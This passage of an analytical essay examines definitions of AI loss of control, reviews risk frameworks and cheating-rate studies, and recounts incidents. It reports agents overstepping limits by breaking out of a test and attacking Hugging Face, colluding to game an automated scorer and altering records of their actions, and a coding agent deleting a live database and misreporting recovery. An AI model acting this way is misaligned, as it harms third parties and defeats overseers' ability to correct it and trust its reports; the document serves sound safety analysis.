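The RAND definition is based on oversight, which an organisation can have without control, as Starbucks Korea did. A shop owner, by contrast, may ignore an agent all night and still be able to stop it with one click. A definition based only on missing oversight would count her agent as out of control. Somani and colleagues avoid this by requiring both that oversight fails to constrain the system and that unintended consequences follow. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, has used the simpler phrase "beyond human oversight", which is more ambiguous.

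Still, oversight deserves attention because it is often lost first. People who stop checking a system's decisions may keep the right to reverse them but gradually lose the knowledge they would need to do so. None of the definitions specifies when this becomes a passive loss of control.

### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues tried to settle how severe a loss of control must be by studying the scenarios researchers describe. They searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, the bill's, and those in the 2025 versions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus. They could estimate what the outcome would cost for only 12 of these, because the others weren't concrete enough.

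They described each of the 12 by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). From this they derived three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
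- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

Eight of the 12 scenarios are Bounded. They include pandemics, a war and failures of critical infrastructure. In one, by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems, which drastically slows hospitals and ports. People eventually pull the systems offline, but the AI resists removal and recovery is slow. The other four are Strict, and all end in human extinction. None is a Deviation, which Stix and colleagues do not count as loss of control, although they acknowledge that it may be an early warning of something worse.

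To plot the scenarios, they converted each cost estimate into a score:

score = 100 × log10(dollars) / log10(5.5 × 10^14)

The scale is logarithmic, with a loss of $1 scoring 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scoring 100. The line between Deviation and Bounded lies at $1.4 billion. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set a threshold of $1 billion for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. The logarithms of 1.4 billion and 550 trillion are about 9.146 and 14.740, so the line falls at 100 × 9.146 / 14.740, or about 62.

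| Cost | Score |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 41 |
| $1.4 billion (the line between Deviation and Bounded) | 62 |
| $30 billion (the cheapest of the 12 scenarios) | 71 |
| $1 trillion | 81 |
| $550 trillion (extinction) | 100 |

On this scale, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. Extinction, at the top, is a loss nearly 400,000 times larger than a score of 62, even though 62 looks more than halfway there. The scores also depend on where the scale starts. If it started at one cent instead of one dollar, $1.4 billion would score 67 instead of 62. Stix and colleagues openly call the units arbitrary, and the order of the scenarios would stay the same, so these are mainly reasons not to read much into the distances between scores. The choice of threshold makes a bigger difference. The same agencies used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure,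 which would put the threshold at 54.

A more serious problem is that a single cost estimate determines both the severity score and the persistence score, so the two are equal for every scenario and all 12 points lie on the graph's diagonal. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that severity and persistence can differ, but believe they are close enough in these cases. That may be so, but the graph can't show whether it is. The harmless program that copies itself everywhere would be persistent without being severe, yet its low cost would make it a Deviation, which is supposed to be easy to contain. An AI system that crashed a power grid and then obeyed the first order to stop would be severe but not persistent.

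Persistence also covers both stopping the AI system and stopping whatever it has started. If a system designed a virus that caused a pandemic, people might regain control of the AI by switching it off but still spend years fighting the disease.

The taxonomy ties Strict, the top of its scale, to extinction, which leaves out cases where people permanently lose control but survive, perhaps in comfort, with no say over their future. A cost estimate would hardly reflect this loss, since the economy might be booming. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their study because its uncertain nature does not suit their method. As a result, the taxonomy handles passive loss of control poorly, though Casper and Mindermann include it in their definition. The need for a cost estimate also favours extinction, whose cost Stix and colleagues admit is unusually easy to estimate.

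They infer from the absence of small scenarios that "loss of control" does not refer to the AI incidents that happen today. The absence is some evidence for this, because the bill's definition was broad enough to let small incidents through their filter. But they had selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about those have little reason to describe small incidents such as a botched purchase. The taxonomy seems more useful to a government deciding which incidents deserve a national response than as a definition of loss of control, since a failure that costs less than $1.4 billion can still be one that nobody is able to stop.

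### Warning signs and levels

A cost estimate is little help to someone who wants to act before the damage is done. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, look for ways to see a loss of control coming. They define it as a hypothetical state in which a system departs so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert undesired and unintended outcomes". Their method comes from the Cold War, when US analysts listed possible signs of an attack, such as a build-up of military equipment, and then watched for them. They call a behaviour to watch for an indicator, and a documented case of it an indication. They propose seven indicators:

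- scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims while appearing to follow the intended ones;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of operators;
- deception, by false statements or by leaving out key information;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- acquiring resources without authorisation;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing a goal that merely coincided with the right one in training;
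- drift, as a system's behaviour gradually gets worse in use.

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious of these. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ignored it and kept going to the right.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then define five warning levels above a baseline of zero:

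| Level | Main signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across different uses; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
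| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised; corrections ineffective; harm at scale |

The lower levels are based mostly on where the behaviour occurs and how often, while harm and concealment become criteria at level 4, so one event can fit several levels. In 2025, for example, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and fabricated data to hide it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the event as isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also find three indicators in it, and it involved concealment and real damage, which are signs of level 4. Stix and colleagues class it as a Deviation. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on which level the world has reached.

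The indicators help people who have to act before control is lost, but they also pick up ordinary faults. For example, one documented indication is insecure code from AI coding assistants. Schreiber and Tippe found security vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. That is a good reason to check the code, but it is not evidence that people cannot correct or stop the assistant.

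The list falls short on passive loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do distinguish losing control *of* AI from losing control *to* AI, which can happen when people gradually surrender decisions, but all seven indicators describe what an AI system does. None of them would show that a ministry's staff had stopped reading the AI recommendations they sign.

### Failures in the control loop

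Safety engineers consider the whole system of people and machines, so they can include the ministry's staff. Barrett and colleagues use an approach that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for safety-critical systems, which combines a model of accidents (STAMP) with a procedure for analysing hazards (STPA). In this approach, a system is safe as long as somebody or something keeps it within certain limits, called safety constraints, and control has failed when the system goes outside them. Control can fail even if the machine is not clever and has no aims of its own, and even if every part works as designed.

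The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, like the one that failed in the Uber test car.

The next step is to look for commands that could go wrong in any of four ways. Suppose a warehouse manager can pause an AI agent that orders stock. She might fail to pause it when it orders ten times too much, or pause it when nothing is wrong, so that the shelves run empty. She might also pause it too late, after the supplier has shipped the goods, or too briefly, so that it restarts before anyone has fixed the fault. Barrett and colleagues expect errors in timing and duration to be particularly hard to prevent with AI, because the system may act much faster than the person in charge of it.

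Finally, the analyst asks why each failure might occur. The manager may trust the agent because it behaved well in tests, without knowing that it could tell it was being tested. She may know that she ought to pause it but hesitate because the business now depends on it. The agent might also evade her command by claiming that she is an impostor. The analysis therefore covers both active loss of control, in which a system resists being stopped, and passive loss of control, in which its owners are reluctant to stop it when they should.

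It also shows how control can weaken before anything goes wrong. Leveson observed that organisations often become complacent after years without an accident. They relax their checks, and their understanding of the system goes out of date. The weaknesses may stay hidden until an event exposes several at once. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits to find them earlier, and a review whenever the system changes. Under the definitions that require an injury or an extreme recovery cost, this weakening would not count as loss of control.

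This makes the approach well suited to a hospital or power company that wants to find the weak points in its own arrangements. It is less suited to comparing incidents, because it has no scale of severity and defines a breach by limits that somebody has chosen. A badly chosen limit could make a minor fault look like a failure of control or leave a serious one uncounted.

Barrett and colleagues sketch different control loops for different phases of a system's life, but they analyse only the operating phase, with a human controller in a simple loop. They do not cover groups of interacting agents, systems that improve themselves, or cases with no single controller. They leave open whether the method could work for AI far more capable than people, but suggest that even then, trying to draw the loop might help designers recognise that they could not control a system and should not build it.

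## Whether systems in use have already escaped control

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents acted for days in ways that their developer, OpenAI, had not directed and did not know about. This was a loss of control if temporary losses count. The 2026 Safety Report uses a stricter definition, under which control must be impossible or extremely costly to regain. Neither this incident nor the similar ones that Anthropic disclosed that year meet that definition. All these agents were in tests or internal use, however. The systems the public uses every day mostly go wrong in smaller ways.

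### A wrong answer and a deleted database

If a chatbot tells a woman that a museum opens on Mondays and she arrives to find it shut, Chin and colleagues would count this as a small loss of control, because she has missed a goal. But she can ignore the chatbot next time, and its developer can correct or withdraw it. The EU wording, which concerns whether people can "reliably direct" a model, would cover her case only if it covered every error, and by that standard a guidebook with the wrong opening hours would also be out of control.

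A case from July 2025 is harder to classify. The software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but it deleted his live database. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he did.

Once the agent disobeyed Lemkin's instruction, nothing else prevented the deletion, because the agent had permission to alter the live database. For a short time he could not reliably direct the agent, though he could still stop it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would count the deletion as a loss of control because the agent acted against its instructions, while Stix and colleagues class it only as a Deviation. The agent's false claim that the data could not be recovered may be more worrying, because if Lemkin had believed it, he would have given up on data he could still get back.

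Without a backup, the damage would have been permanent, but the agent would have been no harder to stop. So irreversible damage doesn't show that people have permanently lost control of the system that caused it.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects similar stories from public websites. It lists 3,607 incidents that users reported, 622 of them involving destructive actions. It rates 79% as negligible or minor and 121, or 3.4%, as severe, meaning that the harm was irreversible or critical. The reports are unverified. Although Lemkin's experience was clearly not unique, they can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong and people are more likely to post about failures.

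### The attack on Hugging Face

The July agents were taking an OpenAI test of how well two of the company's models could attack vulnerable software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now on the market. The other, a more capable model for internal use, accounted for most of the activity. The agents were supposed to solve problems from a benchmark called ExploitGym in a test environment with almost no connection to the outside. Some of the problems may be impossible. OpenAI found that the agents behaved worst when they had a possibly impossible problem and a lot of time to spend on it, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

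*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises findings by METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat on a test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning, the agents most often said they wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Early news reports assumed that they were after the test answers, but the agents had found a way to produce answers within hours.

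The attack began in earnest on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the break-in itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. By the time the company found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, Hugging Face had already done the early work of defence.

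*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but its immediate consequences limited, and adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI then searched its records for other cases. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties and was still searching, according to the news report *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). Some agents had bypassed other organisations' access controls, and some had posted unwanted material on outside websites. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the July attack as the most severe activity of this kind the company has found.

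The incident was a loss of control, though a temporary one. OpenAI had chosen to run an isolated test, but from 8 July until at least 19 July the test was not isolated, and OpenAI did not know that the agents were attacking another company. It could not reliably correct or stop behaviour that it had not noticed. One could argue that OpenAI was in control all along because it could have shut the agents down, but, like Wiener's patient with ataxia, it did not know that it needed to act.

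It was also active, because the agents got around limits that people had set and tried to alter the records of their own actions. Greenblatt found few signs that they were trying to deceive people, since their target was the automated scorer. This affects how we judge the agents' aims, but altered records could still mislead a human reader. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and took no part. Its reasoning appears in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, an online discussion of the findings.

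The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including one that had taken part in the attack. By agreement with OpenAI, they did not examine how well its safeguards worked or how far the break-in reached. The independent evidence is therefore better on what the agents did than on the harm or OpenAI's conduct.

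### Models that nobody can recall, and agents that obey criminals

Perrigo (2026) points out in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that nobody can recall an open-weight model, even if it later proves dangerous, and that users can sometimes strip away its guardrails. Each copy still runs on a computer that somebody can switch off, so this case may be less serious than the developer's permanent loss of control suggests. Sherman (2026) describes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* how a Chinese open-weight model helped in the defence against the July attack. The defenders could direct the model even though its developer could not have recalled it.

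The Safety Report's definition covers only systems that operate outside anyone's control, so it excludes an open-weight model as long as somebody controls each copy. The EU wording doesn't specify whose ability counts. If it means the developer's, then publishing the weights is a loss of control. It seems more accurate to say the developer gave up control deliberately and everyone who downloaded the model gained control of a copy. But no company or government can now reliably stop people from using the model.

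This will matter more as open-weight models improve. Perrigo reports a common view that they trail the best closed models by three to six months. If that is right, anyone may be able to download a model as capable as the July attackers by about January 2027, and each user would then have to contain it. The same models can also help defenders, so the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus finds their net effect hard to assess.

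If criminals tell an AI agent to break into a clinic's computers and it does exactly what they ask, the agent is still under control, because the criminals direct it and can stop it. The clinic has lost control of its records, and the developer has failed to prevent a use it forbids, though it may be able to close the criminals' account if they rent the model.

Uuk and colleagues recommend separating such misuse from loss of control, because the two need different remedies. Following instructions more faithfully would have kept the agents inside OpenAI's test, but it would make an agent used by criminals more dangerous. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control from the developer's standpoint, so read literally, their definition might include the criminals' agent, which its developer cannot steer. They exclude such cases by studying only those that no human intended.

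The verdicts on the five cases are as follows.

| Case | EU Code | Safety Report 2026 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's wrong answer | No, unless every error counts | No | Probably not | An ordinary fault |
| The deleted database | Yes, read literally | No | Yes | A brief failure of direction; the user could still stop the agent |
| The attack on Hugging Face | Yes | No, because OpenAI regained control | Yes | A temporary, active loss of control |
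| An open-weight model | Depends on whose control counts | No, while somebody controls each copy | Not by itself | The developer gave up control and users gained it |
| An agent that obeys criminals | No, because the criminals direct it | No | Perhaps, as use "beyond the scope intended" | Misuse, under the criminals' control |

### The incidents at Anthropic

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has had an agent escape. In April 2026 it disclosed that a copy of its model Mythos, running inside the company, had gained unauthorised access. According to Booth, Anthropic realised this after one of its researchers, who was having lunch in a park, received an email from the model. As in July, the developer learned of the problem only after the model had acted.

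Anthropic later disclosed three evaluations in which a Claude model had started to attack outside systems. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the disclosures, says the company planned an independent review by METR and paused its riskiest reinforcement learning (training by reward). A developer that can pause its training still controls that part of its work, even if some of its agents have escaped a test.

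Other cases appeared outside the developers' own tests, when the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, tested models from both companies. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the models attacked "real people and organizations". *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes deceptive behaviour as well.

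In experiments on cheating, the AI Security Institute tested whether models would report such behaviour when asked afterwards. The models did not consistently admit attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, since they often described the cheating as allowed, but either way their answers were a poor substitute for monitoring.

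### A warning shot or a badly sealed test

The July attack was larger in scale than earlier incidents of its kind, such as the Mythos incident in April. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. Booth reports that observers nonetheless considered the July attack the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, considered it a major warning shot. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, asked what people should expect from much more powerful models if developers cannot contain this one.

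Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety contractor for OpenAI, saw the attack as a sign of weak containment. The test environment let the models reach a service for downloading software, so it was never fully sealed. Khlaaf used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, where engineers often physically disconnect equipment from the internet. By that standard, the attack is mainly evidence of poor engineering.

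In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls focusing on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives stay the same, will search for any gap. She wants developers to train models that are not inclined to cheat.

Khlaaf and Cotra can both be right. Physically disconnecting the July agents would probably have kept them off the internet, and OpenAI could have done it. Khlaaf's remedy suits dangerous tests like that one, but a customer's agent needs internet access to book travel or fix a website, so Cotra's worry also applies to agents in ordinary use.

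In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus blames the company's choices. OpenAI had switched off guardrails that its products would have had, so he regards the result as a kind of upper bound on how badly things could go. He also suspects the industry of stressing its products' dangers to advertise them. In ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), the computer scientist John Thickstun says investors take OpenAI's stories of danger as signs of power. The suspicion is reasonable, but OpenAI did not invent the attack, since Hugging Face had announced the breach before it knew who was responsible.

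Marcus takes some comfort that the system set itself no high-level goal and was only trying to cheat on a test. The investigators' findings, published after he wrote, partly support him, because the agents' schemes mostly served the test. But the agents also organised long projects that nobody had assigned. The lack of a high-level goal is limited comfort, since hundreds of agents broke into a real company for the sake of a score. Marcus expects more such incidents and thinks the industry will slow down only if companies are liable for the harm they cause.

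### Whether loss of control excuses the developer

OpenAI can be at fault even if it lost control of a system, though some people resist the phrase "loss of control" because it seems to excuse the company. A driver who looks at her phone on a wet road, skids and hits a cyclist has lost control of the car, and perhaps nothing she did in the last two seconds could have prevented the collision. She is still at fault for looking at her phone.

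Loss of control sometimes excuses a driver. If she has a sudden heart attack, with no history of illness, few people would blame her for the crash. But if her doctor had warned her not to drive, she would be to blame, even though the car moved in the same way. To judge her, we need to know what risk she could have foreseen and what she did about it.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI had warning signs and could have acted on them sooner. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company saw models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. An employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI concedes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

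Its best defence is that signals often look clear only in hindsight, and few would have predicted that 1,200 supposedly separate agents would work together. Developers also have good reason to test models without guardrails. But removing the guardrails is harder to defend when the isolation is incomplete and nobody is monitoring the test, and a developer can be careless without foreseeing exactly what will go wrong.

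The car comparison is limited because a car does not search for a way off the road. An agent may find a gap that its developer overlooked, so even a careful developer could lose control of one. In this respect OpenAI is more like the owner of a dog that keeps getting out of the garden. The first escape may be bad luck, but after that OpenAI has to close the gaps or restrict its agents.

OpenAI can be responsible for what its agents did and still have lost control of them. If critics say it never lost control, they imply that the agents did what OpenAI wanted, which would make the accusation one of deliberate hacking rather than carelessness. Marcus's complaint about the company's choices is therefore compatible with Cotra's alarm about the agents. OpenAI's legal liability is a separate question.

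### What 19 studies found

One incident can't show how readily AI systems in general would escape control. Uuk and colleagues, in their assessment of October 2026, looked for evidence in 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system to do so. Some studies covered several properties, which made 25 assessments in all. For each one, three of the researchers independently asked how far the study could be trusted in three respects:

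- Construct validity is whether the test really measures the property. A model may seem to know that it is in a test when it has merely memorised the questions.
- Content validity is whether the test covers the whole property or only a part.
- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

They scored each respect as reasonable, as calling for caution or as insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. If any score was "insufficient", they rated the evidence speculative. Otherwise, they rated the property plausible or implausible, depending on whether the evidence was for or against it. They added "highly" if most of the scores were reasonable and "weakly" if most called for caution. They then combined the studies of each property and checked how much stricter or more generous scoring would change the result.

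| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Judgement | Range, from strict to generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a goal that fitted only in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
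| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in how people score success | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
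| Strategic deception | Creating false beliefs to get some result | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise these ratings by judging loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This judgement is not a probability, and it doesn't mean that the risk is small. They also don't calculate how the properties would combine, since nobody has a tested model of that.

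External validity was the weakest point, calling for caution in 24 of the 25 assessments and insufficient in the other. With external validity this weak, the scoring rules allowed a rating of "highly plausible" or "highly implausible" only if both of a study's other scores were reasonable. Only one assessment received either rating, and it was evidence against situational awareness.

The experiments on self-preservation show why the raters were cautious. One study put 16 models in invented crises in which a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. A model that chose the harmful act might have been resisting shutdown, or it might only have been solving a puzzle. In a study of reward hacking, researchers trained models on tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some then rewrote their own reward function, but in less than 1% of cases and after training that might never occur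 naturally. More realistic experiments can be too dangerous to run. No responsible laboratory would let a model loose to see whether it could spread, so the evidence may stay weak even if models have that ability.

Uuk and colleagues assessed only models released up to mid-2025, about a year before the attack on Hugging Face. They were unsure whether reward hacking would appear under natural conditions. In July, hundreds of agents went to great lengths to trick a scorer, although nobody had written a scenario to provoke them. The attack also bears on situational awareness, the one property that Uuk and colleagues rated implausible, because the agents used what they had learned about their circumstances. They read the paper that described their test, wrongly inferred from it that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and acted accordingly.

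This is a single incident at one company, with guardrails off, and it can't replace controlled studies. But the agents attacked real systems, which those studies lacked. Uuk and colleagues repeat a warning from other researchers, who compare today's work on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of the 1970s and fear that people read human-like strategy into simpler behaviour. The incident partly answers that warning, because Hugging Face suffered a break-in however one describes the agents' motives.

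### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan has more recent figures. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of reward hacking under "Loss of control". The test gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. For each of 20 models, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. Cheating includes an agent tampering with the scorer or crossing a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

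The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so current AI systems don't inevitably cheat often. Even within Google, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The figures don't show why some models cheat less. Those models could be better trained, more able to do the tasks honestly, or better at recognizing tests.

Cheating rates also don't measure loss of control itself. Gray Swan could stop any of these agents, and it noticed every cheat it counted. The rates are better understood as warning signs, like the indicators Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose. The title of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, comes from an argument for treating cheating this way. The attack on Hugging Face supports that argument, since it grew out of cheating on a test. But most cheating leads to no such attack, and nobody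 knows what share of it does.

A low average can also hide frequent cheating in one kind of task. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. That score would mislead a company that used the model mainly for that kind of task. Even if the cheating were spread evenly, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would have about 80 cases of cheating a day.

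The rates may be a poor guide to how agents behave in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

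Low scores for models on the market also don't establish how safe a developer's unreleased models are. In the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can now use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Most of the rest came from the internal model, which no outside customer could have tested.

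## Not understanding a system and not controlling it

OpenAI failed to stop the July attack because it did not know about the attack, not because it lacked a theory of how its models work.

People can know a good deal about what an AI system is doing, and what will happen if someone intervenes, without knowing the mechanism inside the model. These two kinds of knowledge are often confused in the argument that AI is out of control because nobody understands it and nobody controls what nobody understands. The argument is valid if "understand" means the same thing in both premises, but it usually doesn't. The first premise is plausible when it refers to the mechanism, while the second is plausible only if understanding means knowing what the system is doing and what an intervention will do.

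### Who does not understand what

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to help decide who gets a loan. An applicant who is turned down may not know that the bank used a model, or what she could have done to get the loan. This is the kind of ignorance the public has, and the bank could fix much of it by explaining the decision in a letter.

The bank, as the deployer, may know little more about the model than the developer's sales staff told it. If the developer tested the model mainly on salaried workers, the bank may not realise that the model gives poor scores to people with irregular incomes. The bank could find this out by running the model on past customers' records, without looking inside it.

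The developer's researchers may know all of this and still be unable to explain how the weights turn an application into a score. That is a gap in scientific knowledge, which neither a letter nor a test on past customers would fill.

Any of these people can be ignorant of a system that the others understand. Before banks had AI models, many scored applicants with a simple table of points. The people who drew up the table understood it completely, but most applicants had never heard of it.

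### Control without an explanation

In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston, and a surgeon cut a tumour from the man's neck. Nobody knew how ether worked, and scientists still disagree about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. But doctors could watch a patient's breathing and change the dose. By the end of 1847 the London physician John Snow had described five degrees of ether's effect and built an inhaler that regulated how much vapour a patient received.

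Doctors at first had poor control over anaesthesia. In January 1848 a 15-year-old girl, Hannah Greener, died within minutes of inhaling chloroform for the removal of a toenail. Anaesthesia has since become very safe, largely through better drugs, training and monitoring. Doctors learned how a given dose affects a given patient and how to notice trouble early, even though it remained unclear how the drugs worked.

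The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, quoted in VentureBeat, warns against a "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that people cannot responsibly use or regulate an AI system unless they fully understand its internals. On this view, the test is whether the system performs reliably under real conditions. Fortune (2025) reports a similar argument from other experts, who point out that human minds are often inscrutable too, and that we depend on other people all day.

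Both replies refute the premise as a general rule, but they don't show that AI is as easy to control as ether or a bookkeeper. Human bodies change very slowly, so what Snow learned from one patient helped him with the next. Developers release new AI models every few months, and a lesson about one may not hold for its successor. A model may also recognise a test and act differently during it, which ether can't do. An employer can audit an AI agent's books as he would a bookkeeper's. But when he hires a bookkeeper without studying her brain, he also relies partly on her wish to keep her job and stay out of prison, and an AI agent has no career to lose.

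### Understanding without control

On 1 August 2012 the US brokerage Knight Capital began using new trading software. A technician had failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers, where an obsolete program started running and kept sending orders. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US markets, Knight made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

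People had written every line of that code, and any competent programmer could have explained it in an afternoon, but Knight's staff had less than an hour. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the obsolete program there as well. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them.

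Knight's staff arguably did not understand their system that morning, if understanding a system includes knowing what it is doing right now. A complete description of the program doesn't provide that knowledge. Even a designer who spots the fault at once might need ten seconds to reach the switch, and a program that sends a thousand orders a second would send 10,000 in that time.

So understanding how a system works is neither necessary nor sufficient for controlling it. An operator needs to see the condition that matters while there is still time to act, and to have a way to change it.

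### Seeing and steering in a system with two parts

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman defined these two needs exactly. A system is controllable if the available inputs can bring it to any chosen state, and observable if someone can work out its internal state from its outputs.

Suppose that a machine has two parts whose temperatures drift away from their targets. Call the deviations x₁ and x₂. The operator has one dial, u, and one gauge, y. The equations are

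x′ = Ax + Bu and y = Cx,

where x′ is the rate at which the deviations change. A = diag(1, 2) means that each deviation feeds on itself, the second twice as strongly as the first. B describes how strongly the dial acts on each part, and C how much each part contributes to the gauge.

Let B = (1, 1), so that the dial acts equally on both parts, and C = (1, 0), so that the gauge shows only part 1. The operator can steer the two temperatures separately with this single dial because their deviations from the targets grow at different rates. Suppose he starts at the targets and gives the dial a brief push that makes both parts 1 degree too warm. After 0.69 units of time, part 1 is 2 degrees too warm and part 2 is 4 degrees too warm. If he then cools both parts by 2 degrees with a second brief push, part 1 returns to its target and part 2 is still 2 degrees too warm, so he has moved part 2 alone.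 With suitable pushes he can reach any combination of temperatures.

But he won't know which pushes to give, because he can't see part 2. Suppose part 1 is exactly on target and part 2 is off by 0.01 degrees. If he leaves the dial alone, the gauge will always read zero, but after 5 units of time part 2 will be off by 0.01 × e¹⁰, or about 220 degrees.

Now let B = (1, 0) and C = (1, 1), so that the dial acts only on part 1 and the gauge shows the sum of the deviations. The operator can work out how far off each part is. Suppose the dial is at zero, and the gauge reads 5 and is rising at a rate of 8. Then x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ + 2x₂ = 8, so part 1 is off by 2 degrees and part 2 by 3. He can keep track of part 2's deviation this way, but the dial has no effect on it, and one unit of time later it will have grown to about 22 degrees.

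Engineers can check for these problems without simulating the machine. To test controllability, they make a matrix whose columns are B and AB. To test observability, they make another whose rows are C and CA. The rank of a matrix is the number of its independent rows or columns, and a system with two states passes each test if that test's matrix has rank 2. In the table, a semicolon starts a new row.

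| Dial and gauge | Controllability matrix | Observability matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = (1, 1), C = (1, 0) | [1 1; 1 2], determinant 1, rank 2 | [1 0; 1 0], determinant 0, rank 1 | The operator can steer both parts but cannot see part 2 |
| B = (1, 0), C = (1, 1) | [1 1; 0 0], determinant 0, rank 1 | [1 1; 1 2], determinant 1, rank 2 | The operator can see both parts but cannot move part 2 |

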